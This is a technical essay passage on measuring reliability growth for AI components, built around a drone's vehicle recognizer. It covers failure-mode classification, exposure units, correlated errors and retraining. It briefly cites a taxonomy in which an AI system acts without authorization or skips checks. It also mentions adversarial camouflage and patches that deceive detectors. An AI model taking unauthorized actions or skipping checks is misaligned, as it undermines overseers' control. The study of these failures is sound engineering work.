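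The labeling problem is also a fault, but in the data. Suppose the labelers used an outdated guide and left the flatbeds unmarked in 600 of 40,000 images. Training then rewarded the recognizer for treating flatbeds as background. An auditor can find the 600 images without knowing about the missed truck, and labelers can correct them without changing the rest. But the recognizer must be retrained before the correction affects the drone, and retraining may change how it handles any vehicle. The board can reasonably classify this as a B-mode, a mode that the program will correct, as long as nobody assumes that the correction will affect only flatbeds.

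The board would probably argue longest about the snow. The developer can say that the drone met every requirement in the contract. The users can answer that they operate in winter and have no use for a drone that misses half the trucks. By the definitions above, the users are right that it was a failure, and the fault is an omission in the requirement. Whether the developer should pay for it is a contractual question that doesn't affect the failure rate in January. Correcting the requirement won't improve detection, so the program also has to train on winter images or keep the drone away from snow. Avoiding snow would reduce failures by limiting where the drone can be used.

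Suppose the board has rejected all of these explanations for why the recognizer missed the camouflaged truck. The lens is clean and the code is correct. The requirement covers camouflaged vehicles, and the training images include hundreds of them with accurate labels, but none shows this particular pattern of netting.

### Why the camouflaged truck is hard to file

A simplified version of the recognizer shows why nobody can point to the cause. Suppose its last stage scores each patch of the image by adding up the contributions of 1,000 visual features, and marks a vehicle if the score is above 0.5. An uncovered truck scores 0.82. Under the netting, 400 of the features each contribute 0.001 less, so the score drops to 0.42 and the recognizer doesn't mark the truck. No single feature is responsible. An engineer could increase the weight of one feature until the recognizer marked this truck,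 but that weight also contributes to the score of every other patch, including bushes and sheds. In a real network, the features come from many earlier layers that have the same problem.

The threshold is one number, which the engineer can find and change. Lowering it to 0.4 would catch the truck, but also every bush that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), an IDA paper written for the Pentagon's developmental testers, describes this situation using a Doppler radar, which detects targets by their motion. If the radar loses fast-moving targets, something is wrong with the implementation and engineers should be able to fix it. With slow targets, a higher threshold suppresses false alarms from the wind but also loses real detections. For stationary targets, some backgrounds may be indistinguishable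 from the target, and no design within the size and power limits would work. The paper therefore sorts shortcomings into those engineers can fix, those they can trade against something else, and those users must endure. It adds that for many autonomous systems, no theory predicts which problems are easy and which are hard.

A failure mode also needs a boundary, because its rate depends on which events belong to it. The boundary was clear for the cracked joint, since every dropout from that joint counted. For the truck, the testers can look for the triggering condition by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the recognizer misses the truck on nine of ten passes with the netting on, but on only one of ten with it off. The netting matters, but with the netting still on, the recognizer misses only three times out of ten at half the altitude and five out of ten with the sun overhead. The mode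 could be "this netting", "any netting seen from high up" or "any vehicle with a broken outline in low light". Each description covers a different set of future failures with a different rate, and the testers can't tell from these passes which is right.

The number of failure modes is therefore uncertain as well. Avižienis and colleagues observe that independent faults may cause similar errors and related faults may cause distinct ones, so even in conventional systems, the similarity of errors is an unreliable guide to whether they share a fault. A recognizer might miss one netted truck because the texture resembles scrub and another because the netting hides the wheels, yet the incident reports would look alike. It might also miss a netted truck and an uncovered tank because of the same weakness with low contrast.

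Researchers who need to count faults in neural networks have turned to clustering. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) describes the procedure:

1. Collect the images that the network classified wrongly, from both the test set and the training set.
2. Run them through a second, general-purpose network that turns each image into a list of visual features.
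3. Add the correct class and the mistaken one to each list.
4. Group images with similar lists, and count each group as one fault.

The method addresses the problem that many wrong answers may share a cause, so a test that produces a hundred of them may have found fewer faults than a test that produces ten. Its developers call it an approximation and acknowledge that engineers can address such faults only by retraining, not by debugging. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) still use it in *CAFD* to compare ways of selecting test images. They report that the method's developers used two numerical scores to help choose its settings and then inspected the clusters by hand, and that images in the same cluster seemed to fail for the same reason.

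That is adequate for comparing two test methods, since any miscounting affects both, but a growth analyst needs the number itself to be right. Suppose the drone misses 12 netted trucks at even intervals over 400 hours, and the program plans fixes with an effectiveness of 0.7. The observed failure rate is 12/400, or 0.03 per hour, and the fixes would reduce it to 0.009. Crow's projection then adds an allowance for unseen modes, equal to the effectiveness factor times the rate at which new modes were still appearing.

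If the board classifies all 12 misses as a single mode, new modes have practically stopped appearing. The allowance is less than 0.001, and the projection is about 100 hours between misses. If the board classifies them as 12 different modes, new modes are still appearing at 0.03 per hour. The allowance is then 0.021, the total is 0.03, and the projection is 33 hours, no better than before the fixes. The flights and misses are the same in both cases, so the threefold difference comes entirely from the board's judgment about which misses are the same problem.

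### What misfiling costs

The larger risk is filing a limitation as a correctable fault. The earlier drone, with 0.002 failures per hour from A-modes and 0.008 from B-modes, had a growth potential (the ceiling on its MTBF) of about 227 hours. Now suppose that half of the B-mode rate comes from misses like the camouflaged truck and that the program can't correct them. The lowest reachable intensity becomes

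0.006 + (1 − 0.7) × 0.004 = 0.0072

and the growth potential falls to about 139 hours. Even perfect fixes for everything else would bring the drone to only 167 hours.

A goal of 170 hours would have looked prudent, because it is 75% of the supposed potential and within the range that the Department of Defense recommends. The program may also believe it has met that goal, because the planning formula gives an MTBF of about 171 hours once testing has exposed 74% of the B-mode rate and engineers have issued their fixes. If the fixes did nothing for the misfiled half, the true MTBF is about 126 hours. The curve would not show this shortfall until somebody flew the drone again in conditions that brought the misses back.

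The board can also make the opposite mistake by treating every recognizer failure as inherent to neural networks and classifying it as an A-mode. That would include failures from the unmarked flatbeds, which contribute 0.001 per hour. The growth potential would then drop from 227 to 196 hours, and the program would stop looking for labels that it could have corrected in a few days.

Whether a failure has a fault behind it is a slightly different question from whether it is an A-mode or a B-mode. A cracked lens in an off-the-shelf camera is an obvious fault, but it may still be an A-mode because the program can't redesign the camera. A performance limitation could be a B-mode if the program has a way to reduce it. The analyst then needs a separate effectiveness factor for it, since the historical average of 0.7 comes from conventional systems. If the disputed half of the B-mode rate gets a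 factor of 0.4 instead of 0.7, the growth potential is 179 hours. The program has to measure how much of the failure rate retraining removes.

### The case for calling it a data fault

Many engineers would object that this distinction is unnecessary. They would say that the recognizer missed the truck because its developers never trained it on that netting, and that this omission is a fault in the data, in the requirement that governed the data, or in the process that collected it. On this view, the board should write "training data" in the cause column without further analysis.

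The definitions support the objection. A missing set of images qualifies as a "hypothesized cause of an error". ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it keeps the two separate because they need different measures.

The objection also has experimental support. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes eight faults that researchers planted in image classifiers by training them on biased data. One classifier was supposed to tell castles from palaces but relied on whether the sky was cloudy. The researchers' method often detected the planted faults, for example by generating images in which a building's class appeared to change as the sky clouded over. Faults in data can therefore be specific and discoverable, and someone who finds one knows what to do about it. In this case, the remedy is to collect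 images of each type of building under the kind of sky its training images lacked. The experiment favored the method because each planted fault affected only two classes and involved one feature that people could name. The researchers say that natural faults may be less intuitive.

The objection is therefore right about the unmarked flatbeds. It is also right about the snow, which was missing from the requirement. It would be right about the camouflage too if the data plan had called for this netting and the collection team had skipped it. In a borderline example from Sparrow and colleagues, an image classifier that is supposed to recognize cats was trained only on house cats and tigers, and does badly on cougars. They call this "neither an error in the design nor a bug in the code". But somebody who knew that cougars were in scope could have noticed from the list of training images that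 they were missing, and can add them.

In each of these examples, an engineer could have found the problem by comparing the data with a standard that existed before the failure. The scoring board can use the same test. There is a fault to correct if a reviewer who had never heard of the missed truck could have flagged the data as defective. The miss alone is not enough evidence, because "data fault" would then be only another name for the miss.

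The camouflaged truck fails this test. No finite data set contains every pattern of netting, so the absence of one pattern doesn't distinguish bad data from good. It doesn't distinguish failures from successes either. Suppose testers fly over ten trucks, each under a different pattern that was missing from training, and the recognizer finds seven. The missing patterns can't by themselves explain the three misses, because the training data also lacked the patterns on the seven trucks it found.

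Adding images of the three patterns would probably fix the three misses, which is a good reason to collect them. A defender of the objection could reply that this makes the missing images a cause in the sense engineers normally use. But a fault in a growth model has a narrower meaning. The model assumes a set of failure modes with fixed rates, and each correction removes part of that set. An adversary can paint a new pattern next month, and every pattern that nobody has photographed would have to count as another fault already in the data, so the set would have no definite size. For some trucks, there may be no images to add that would help, because the netting and the scrub produce the same pixels from that altitude.

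The distinction is not perfectly clear for conventional systems either. Engineers can always trace a root cause further back, from the cracked joint to the missing clamp to the vibration test that nobody ordered, and they stop where they find something they can change. But adding the clamp protects the joint on every flight that would have flexed it, including flights nobody has imagined. Training on images of one netting pattern may help with similar patterns, but the engineers don't know how similar they have to be. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges that a wrong classification doesn't necessarily imply a bug, since no such network can guarantee complete accuracy.

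### Failure-mode analysis for AI

Reliability engineers usually try to anticipate failures before a board has to score them. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part could fail, along with the likely causes, the effects, the signs that would reveal the failure, and the controls that would prevent or limit it. Several groups have tried to extend the method to learned components.

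An early attempt, *Reliability Engineering of Autonomous Systems incorporating Machine Learning* (Gula, Ellis and colleagues, 2019), rated the effects of the two kinds of mistake a vehicle's pedestrian detector can make, classing a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and a false alarm as minor. These ratings help in deciding which errors to reduce first, but "missed pedestrian" doesn't identify a cause. A growth analyst who treated it as a single failure mode would be combining misses caused by a cracked lens with misses caused by camouflage.

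Fault trees, which work backward from an unwanted event to its possible causes, can at least separate the categories. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) presents a tree for an alert that depends on a learned component detecting signs in camera images. The analysis assumes that the camera works normally and treats insufficient performance by the learned component as a basic event, separate from random hardware failures. The analyst gives a basic event a probability and doesn't break it down into further causes, so the tree can include a limitation whose inner cause is unknown without claiming to explain it.

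In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) studied a hands-off driving feature that switches on by mistake because the car's perception system confuses an ordinary road with the motorway beside it. A conventional malfunction analysis attached no special safety requirements to the feature, since the driver remains responsible. An analysis of insufficiencies found a hazard that needed further assessment, and a cause tree showed how a latent learning problem could contribute to it. They proposed confirming the car's location with several different sensors. This leaves the learning problem in place, though it may well be the best engineering answer.

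The most ambitious recent scheme comes from Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, who sort failures into four levels:

- **Level 1, technical components:** wrong predictions, inputs that drift away from the training data, software faults and slow responses.
- **Level 2, the operational loop:** individual outputs look plausible, but the system picks the wrong tool, skips a check or asks for help too late.
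- **Level 3, conduct:** the system does something that it had no authorization to do.
- **Level 4, networks and governance:** reliability is lost in the handoffs between several AI systems, or through weak oversight of them.

An incident can involve more than one level, and a severe one can involve all four. The levels would help a board ask better questions about a drone that acts on its own detections. If the recognizer gave the netted truck a score just under the threshold and the drone left without a second pass, the board could record a Level 1 miss and a Level 2 failure to check. Engineers can program and test the second pass even if they never learn why the score was low.

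The scheme helps less in deciding whether there is a fault. Pan and colleagues put wrong predictions at Level 1 alongside software and infrastructure failures, and describe all of them as failures "in a classical sense". The coordinate bug, the unmarked flatbeds and the camouflaged truck would all be Level 1 failures, although their prospects of repair are completely different. The accompanying FMEA table is more informative. For drift, it lists causes such as new users and new sensors, which are changes around the component, not defects in it. The controls it lists are monitoring, targeted re-evaluation and more conservative handling of doubtful cases. These detect or contain the problem without removing it, so an analyst shouldn't record them as fixes to the recognizer, though they may well reduce failures of the whole drone.

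Pan and colleagues count retraining as a repair when they apply reliability growth to AI, which makes the board's filing decisions more important. They also list the lack of an agreed failure definition among the field's main challenges and call for standard categories of AI failure for programs to use in incident reporting. Until such categories exist, a scoring board can record the condition that triggered each miss, note whether anyone found a cause through a check independent of the miss, and group the unexplained misses separately. The analyst can then calculate the growth potential twice, counting that group first as correctable and then as permanent. For the drone above, this would give the program manager a range of 139 to 227 hours.

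## Choosing what to count failures against

After a scoring board decides which events are failures, an analyst has to choose a unit of exposure to count them against. Most hardware programs quickly settle on flight hours for aircraft and miles for trucks. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues add task-hours and tool calls (the occasions when an AI system runs another program), and warn that a failure count without any exposure is not a rate. The drone's recognizer is on during every flight hour but can miss a vehicle only when one is in view, so flight hours measure its exposure indirectly.

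### An MTBF built from encounters

Suppose the recognizer misses one vehicle in 1,000 in clear air and one in 20 in smoke, and the drone encounters ten vehicles an hour. The MTBF then depends on the operational profile, which here is just the share of encounters that happen in smoke. If that share is 5%, the average probability of a miss is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345

At ten encounters an hour, this gives 0.0345 misses per hour, or an MTBF of about 29 hours. With more conditions, the formula is

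MTBF = 1 / [r × (p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …)]

where r is the number of encounters per hour, p₁ is the share of encounters in condition 1, and e₁ is the probability of a miss in that condition.

| Encounters in smoke | Average miss probability | Misses per hour | MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00100 | 0.0100 | 100 hours |
| 5% | 0.00345 | 0.0345 | 29 hours |
| 10% | 0.00590 | 0.0590 | 17 hours |
| 50% | 0.02550 | 0.2550 | 3.9 hours |
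| 100% | 0.05000 | 0.5000 | 2 hours |

Going from 5% to 50% smoke cuts the MTBF from 29 hours to about 4, although the recognizer's weights stay the same. Going from 50% to 5% can look like reliability growth even though nobody has fixed anything. If testers fly 500 hours at 50% smoke and then 500 hours at 5%, they should expect about 128 misses followed by 17. A power law through the cumulative totals has a β of about 0.18, which means faster growth than the historical range for defense programs.

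MTBF also depends on the number of vehicles. Over desert where it encounters only one vehicle an hour, the same recognizer at 5% smoke has an MTBF of 290 hours. The analyst can remove this effect by reporting misses per vehicle, here 0.00345, but that figure still depends on the smoke. False alarms would be better counted per hour or per square kilometer searched, because the recognizer can mark a bush as a truck where there are no vehicles.

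The formula uses shares of encounters, which may differ from shares of flying time. Suppose 5% of flight hours are smoky, but the fighting that causes the smoke also attracts vehicles, so the drone meets 30 vehicles an hour in smoke instead of 10. The MTBF is then about 12 hours instead of 29.

Even a correct average can mislead someone planning a mission. With an MTBF of 29 hours, the usual formula gives a 71% chance of flying ten hours without a miss. That is about right if every mission has a little smoke in it. But if one mission in 20 takes place entirely in smoke and the others in clear air, the clear missions have a 90% chance of no misses and the smoky ones less than 1%. The average over all missions is then 86%, so the formula's 71% is too low for the average and for clear missions, and far too high for smoky ones.

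### How hardware differs

Hardware failure rates depend on conditions too, but engineers can often calculate how. For many electronic parts, the Arrhenius equation makes the failure rate proportional to

e^(−E/kT)

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an activation energy that depends on the failure mechanism. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, warming a part from 40°C to 60°C multiplies its failure rate by about 4.7. For ball bearings, the standard formula makes life fall with the cube of the load, so doubling the load cuts life to an eighth.

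These relations hold only while the same physical mechanism is at work. Within that range, testers can run parts hot for a few weeks and calculate how they would perform over years of normal use.

No such equation exists for smoke. Testers could measure the miss rate at several smoke densities and draw a curve, which would be useful for that kind of smoke. The curve would be little help in predicting the miss rate in dust or fog, and the miss rate might jump at a density that nobody tested. Pan and colleagues apply accelerated testing to AI, using stresses such as injected errors and bad weather. They aim to find out how performance degrades and whether the system can detect and contain the problem, which is a more modest goal than calculating a failure rate for normal use.

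### One error or sixty

Suppose the recognizer loses a truck for two seconds. At 30 frames a second, that is 60 errors if the analyst counts frames and one if the analyst counts events. The operator would hardly notice 60 single-frame errors scattered over an hour, but might lose track of the truck during a two-second gap that comes just as the drone turns away.

Treating frames as independent trials would lead an analyst to conclude that two-second losses never happen, even when one happens every hour. If each of the ten vehicles per hour stays in view for ten seconds, the camera records 3,000 frames an hour with a vehicle in them. One two-second loss per hour affects 60 of those frames, an error rate of 2%. If errors in successive frames were independent, the probability that all the frames in a given run of 60 would be wrong would be 0.02⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁰².

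Counting frames also exaggerates how much a test has shown. Ten such losses produce 600 frame errors. The standard error of the count would be about 4% for 600 independent events, but it is 32% for ten.

A program can avoid this with a rule in its failure definition. For example, it could count a failure when a vehicle in view has no marker for more than one second, and merge losses of the same vehicle that are less than five seconds apart. The numbers are a matter of judgment, but the program should set them before the test, because changing them changes the MTBF.

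Clustering doesn't stop at the level of the single vehicle. Ten trucks in a convoy may all have the same netting, and smoke from one fire can cover a whole afternoon's flying. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information such groups contain. If n observations come in groups of m, and the correlation within a group is ρ, they are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 200 trucks in convoys of ten and a correlation of 0.5, a test that appears to have 200 trials has the equivalent of about 36. This is a practical concern, since failure counts from self-driving cars on public roads can vary more than independent events would, as Pan and colleagues found.

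### Copies that fail together

Engineers often use redundancy to make a system more reliable. If one radio fails on 5% of missions, two radios that fail independently will both be out on only 0.25%. Radio failures are sometimes related, for instance when both radios came from the same bad batch. Two copies of a recognizer have the same weights, so if both receive the same image and one misses a truck, the other will too. In smoke, where each copy misses 5% of vehicles, the pair also misses 5%.

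Two drones looking from different angles receive different images, so their misses overlap less. For two recognizers that each miss a share p, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p at 5% and ρ at 0.5, both miss about 2.6% of vehicles, ten times the figure for independent errors. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents running on the same model often failed together, and advise against multiplying component reliabilities unless there is evidence of independence.

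Buying the second recognizer from another company would help, but perhaps less than expected. Suppose the two products have the clear-air and smoke miss rates above and err independently within each condition. At 5% smoke, each misses 0.345% of vehicles. Both will miss about 1 vehicle in 7,900, rather than the 1 in 84,000 found by multiplying their overall miss rates, because smoke raises both miss rates at the same time.

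Shared weights also affect whether analysts can combine test hours from different drones. Adding the hours of two identical prototype drones is reasonable for bearings and solder joints, since each drone has its own. But if both drones fly over the same trucks on the same afternoon, the second provides little new information about the recognizer they share.

### When an opponent chooses the conditions

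An operational profile assumes that each condition occurs with a known probability. In war, the opponent can change those probabilities. An opponent who learns that the drone has trouble with smoke can light fires, and the MTBF in the example then drops toward 2 hours. Fielding the drone may itself change the profile, because it gives the opponent a reason to experiment to find out what makes the drone fail.

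*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) separates intentional failures, which somebody provokes, from unintentional ones. In some of its examples of intentional failures, altered road signs and patterned patches on moving vehicles deceive a car's object detector. The distinction is harder to apply to a military recognizer because the people being watched routinely hide their vehicles, so a truck under camouflage netting is both a typical input and an attack.

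Opponents can attack hardware too, for example by jamming a radio. But their options against a recognizer are harder to list, and some cost no more than paint. Averages are particularly bad at capturing these attacks. If one paint pattern in a million defeats the recognizer, it adds almost nothing to an average over random patterns, but an opponent who finds it can put it on every truck.

It is safer to report a separate MTBF for each condition that an opponent could plausibly create, such as 100 hours in clear air and 2 hours in smoke, and let commanders judge which they will face. An analyst could instead calculate a single MTBF by assigning probabilities to the opponent's behavior, perhaps with help from a team that plays the enemy in exercises, but the result would depend on guesses about people who are trying to make the system fail.

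### Dividing the input space into cells

The smoke example has two conditions, and a real camera sees vastly more. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the same calculation to a very large number of conditions. The group came mainly from the University of Liverpool and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Instead of an MTBF, their model estimates λ, the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong:

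λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here Op(x) is the operational profile, written as a probability density over every possible input x, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can evaluate this integral directly, so the model approximates it in four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the size, measure how close together two examples with different labels can be, and make the cells smaller than that.
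2. Estimate how often each cell occurs in use. The usual technique, kernel density estimation, spreads each observed example into a small hump and adds up the humps.
3. Estimate how often the classifier errs in each cell by giving it random inputs from that cell.
4. Multiply each cell's frequency by its error rate and add the results, carrying the uncertainty of both estimates into an upper confidence bound.

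To score errors in step 3, the analyst needs each cell's correct label. A cell with labeled examples takes its label from them. If the examples disagree, the model makes the conservative assumption that the whole cell counts as errors. A cell with no labeled examples takes the label the classifier gives most often to inputs there.

Dong and colleagues first tried this on made-up data in which each input is a point in a square, which they divided into 250 × 250 cells. The classifier's average error rate over all cells was 0.30%. As with the smoke effect, most errors occurred where inputs were most common, in this case near the middle of the square, so λ was higher, at 0.49%. The 97.5% upper bound they report on λ, also 0.49%, looks too tight. It follows from their formula only if the number they print as the variance is really a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be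 about 0.9%.

Images are much harder, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Each image in the underwater case study has 256 × 256 pixels with three color values each, or 196,608 numbers. Even splitting each number's range in half would create about 10⁵⁹¹⁸⁵ cells. The researchers therefore trained a second network to compress each image into 8 numbers and estimated the profile in that smaller space. They measured error rates in a random sample of cells centered on images rebuilt from the compressed data.

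They applied this version to two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and to two robots. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognize six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. The other was a real ground vehicle that read five kinds of traffic sign. For each, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images to make it less sensitive to small changes.

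Adversarial training lowered λ on both image collections and on the underwater vehicle. On CIFAR-10, λ fell even though the ordinary test error rose from 8.5% to 16.3%. On the ground vehicle, the training cut a standard measure of detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers concluded that too large a loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit. These results show that λ measures something different from test error. Showing that λ predicts failures would require comparing it with a count of failures in later use.

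The method's assumptions are also demanding:

- **The data follow the operational profile.** Developers often collect training images evenly across categories instead. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reweighting the data or estimating the profile during operation.
- **The classifier is mostly right in every empty cell.** If it is wrong throughout a region, its own votes make the wrong answer the official one and the region appears reliable. The researchers call this a strong assumption. It would fail for unfamiliar camouflage that the recognizer consistently takes for scrub.
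- **Successive inputs are independent.** Frames of video are not, so λ per frame has the same problem as the 60 errors in two seconds.

The shortcut for images can also count a scene's frequency twice. It samples cells around the collected images and then weights each cell by its estimated frequency. If the images already follow the profile, common scenes are already common in the sample before the weighting. In the drone example, if clear and smoky scenes took up equal volumes of the compressed space, the double counting would shrink smoke's effective share from 5% to about 0.3% and raise the MTBF from 29 to 88 hours.

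A program can still use the basic idea with a few dozen cells that people define by hand, such as "snow, low sun, above 300 meters". Testers measure the miss rate in each cell, and the analyst combines the results using the expected profile. Crow's balanced test intervals require testers to keep the mix of conditions constant. With separate miss rates, the analyst can correct for an uneven mix afterward and recalculate the MTBF for a new theater without more test flights, as long as the theater contains no new conditions.

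### The case for time

Hours still have advantages. Commanders plan in hours, and an analyst can add the recognizer's failure rate to the engine's only if both use the same unit. If every mission brings a similar number and mix of encounters, misses will also arrive at a steady average rate, much as failures do in hardware with many parts of mixed ages. For some AI failures, time is the natural unit. Mishra and colleagues demonstrate their approach on service-status data from platforms such as OpenAI's, and hours suit outages well, though they would not suit wrong answers, which a service can give without going down.

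A constant rate over time might even describe AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The data came from the research organization METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields, and recorded how long people took. If T₅₀ is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

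2^(−t/T₅₀)

This is the constant-MTBF formula with human working time as the exposure, and T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-day tasks would succeed on 25% of two-day tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps and that failing any step fails the task.

The proposal predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR estimated a task length of 15 minutes at 80% success and a half-life of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, but said nobody knew whether the pattern would hold on other sets of tasks.

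Other explanations fit about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task of length t is T₅₀/(T₅₀ + t), where T₅₀ is the length at which the chance is 50%. This predicts that the 80% length is exactly 0.25 times T₅₀, without assuming that the risk of failure builds up minute by minute.

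Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted another researcher's finding that a Weibull curve described METR's data better. The Weibull formula,

e^(−(t/s)^k)

has a scale s and a shape k. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

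The choice of curve matters little at moderate reliability but a great deal at high reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks and has a constant failure rate, it should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 9 minutes. Under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, that limit falls to about 30 seconds. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% limit 20 times as long, and he concludes that such limits are "deeply uncertain".

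### Why the curve cannot settle it

The failure rate across tasks can fall even when the rate within each task stays constant. If one in 20 of the ten-hour drone missions is in smoke and the rest are in clear air, the pooled rate of first misses starts at 0.0345 per hour. After ten hours it is about 0.010, because nearly all the smoky missions have had their first miss and dropped out of the calculation. Each drone's own rate stays the same. Ord raised this possibility for easy and hard tasks in a footnote to the original proposal.

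Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. Every Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, as well as the simple chess-style curve, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Zhao also simulated data with constant rates and varied difficulty, and the fitted k was 0.53, close to the estimates for real agents.

Repeated runs of the same task help separate differences in difficulty from chance. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its runs. If two runs of the same task always agree, the tasks differ in difficulty. If they agree only half the time, the tasks are equally hard and chance decides the outcome. Zhao used repeated runs to reanalyze METR's data and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For several of the strongest models, the results pointed to rising rates.

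This reanalysis assumes that the first ten minutes of a long task are as hard as a ten-minute task. Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous answer. The language model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length, 24 steps and 48 steps, with the first 24 steps identical. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. A second model did even worse on the shared steps of its longer chains.

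Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, so it was partly an effect of the input. When Zhao gave the model the second half of the chain as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Arithmetic chains are far simpler than METR's tasks, and both models were small, but the experiment still shows that a failure rate per step can depend on how many steps the user asks for. A test program that measures an agent's failure rate on short tasks and extrapolates to long ones may therefore overstate its reliability on the long ones.

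Another unit of exposure is the conversational turn. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) analyzed 36,951 turns of dialogue with nine language models. Each conversation began with a question the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages meant to talk it out of the answer, for example by citing an expert or claiming that everyone disagreed. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure.

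The failure rate rose sharply when a message differed abruptly in meaning from the one before, by an estimated factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Gradual change over the whole conversation appeared to protect the models, which Li and colleagues interpret as adaptation. That result is less convincing because a conversation has to survive many turns to accumulate much change, so survival may be causing the change rather than the reverse. Since every message was an attack, these rates are little guide to how often the models fail with ordinary users.

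The study also suggests that a failure rate that depends on the input could be used to warn of failures. Li and colleagues built a monitor that re-estimates the risk at every turn. In held-out conversations, it warned before the failure in 76% of those that failed and raised a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't. A drone could do something similar by measuring the smoke in its images and alerting the operator when to expect misses.

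### Measuring consistency separately from success

An average success rate leaves out whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, try to measure this and related properties with twelve scores in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost.
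- **Robustness:** how much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules such as not exposing personal data, and how much harm results.

For consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, calculate its success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Two agents can both succeed half the time overall and get different scores. If one always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others, its score is 1. If the other has a 50% chance on every task, its true score is 0, although with five runs per task, chance alone would raise the measured score to about 0.2. When a user can recognize a success and allows three attempts, the second agent will complete 87.5% of the tasks, while the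 first will still complete only 50%.

Rabanser and colleagues applied the scores to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Success rates rose considerably over that period, but the overall reliability score improved only a little, and barely at all on the assistant tasks. Agents handled tool failures well, but some were still sensitive to rewording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

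These scores measure "reliability" in a broader sense than an engineer would use. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score for consistency of outcome. The predictability score depends partly on success, since an agent that always succeeds and predicts this with full confidence scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time and accurately reports 50% confidence scores 0.75. The researchers keep safety out of the overall score so that averaging can't hide a rare catastrophe, and they exclude deliberate attacks from the study. None of the scores includes a measure of exposure, so an analyst cannot convert them into an MTBF.

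The test procedure is easier to apply to the drone than the scores are. Testers already varying the altitude and light to find a triggering condition can also fly each pass five times without changing anything between passes. With frozen weights, the recognizer gives practically the same answer to the same image, so if it finds the truck on three passes and misses it on two, the images differed, and the recordings can help testers find out how.

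## Judging whether retraining fixed the problem

Suppose repeated passes have shown that the drone's recognizer misses trucks under camouflage netting far more often than uncovered ones, and the scoring board has classified those misses as a B-mode. As with the cracked solder joint, testers can reproduce the failure, here by flying over netted trucks. But analysts find only a condition that makes misses likely, not a cracked part or bad labels. To fix this, developers photograph more netted trucks, label the images and retrain the recognizer before the drone flies again.

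The program now needs a fix effectiveness factor, the fraction of the failure mode's rate that the fix removed. Engineers could calculate this factor for the clamp that protected the joint by counting video dropouts. For retraining, counting the netted trucks the model misses isn't enough, because the new weights also affect its output on every other image.

### What engineers can change

Retraining is one of several possible repairs, and the hardest to check.

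| Repair | What it changes | What it can make worse | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Potentially every weight | Anything the recognizer used to get right | New examples of the condition, plus a broad retest |
| A different threshold | Which scores count as a vehicle | False alarms if lower, misses if higher | Recalculate the results from saved scores |
| An added rule or monitor | Only cases where the rule applies | Correct outputs that the rule overrides | Count its correct and mistaken activations |
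| A narrower operating envelope | Where people use the drone | The range of missions it can fly | Confirm that it stays inside the limits, and measure the miss rate there |

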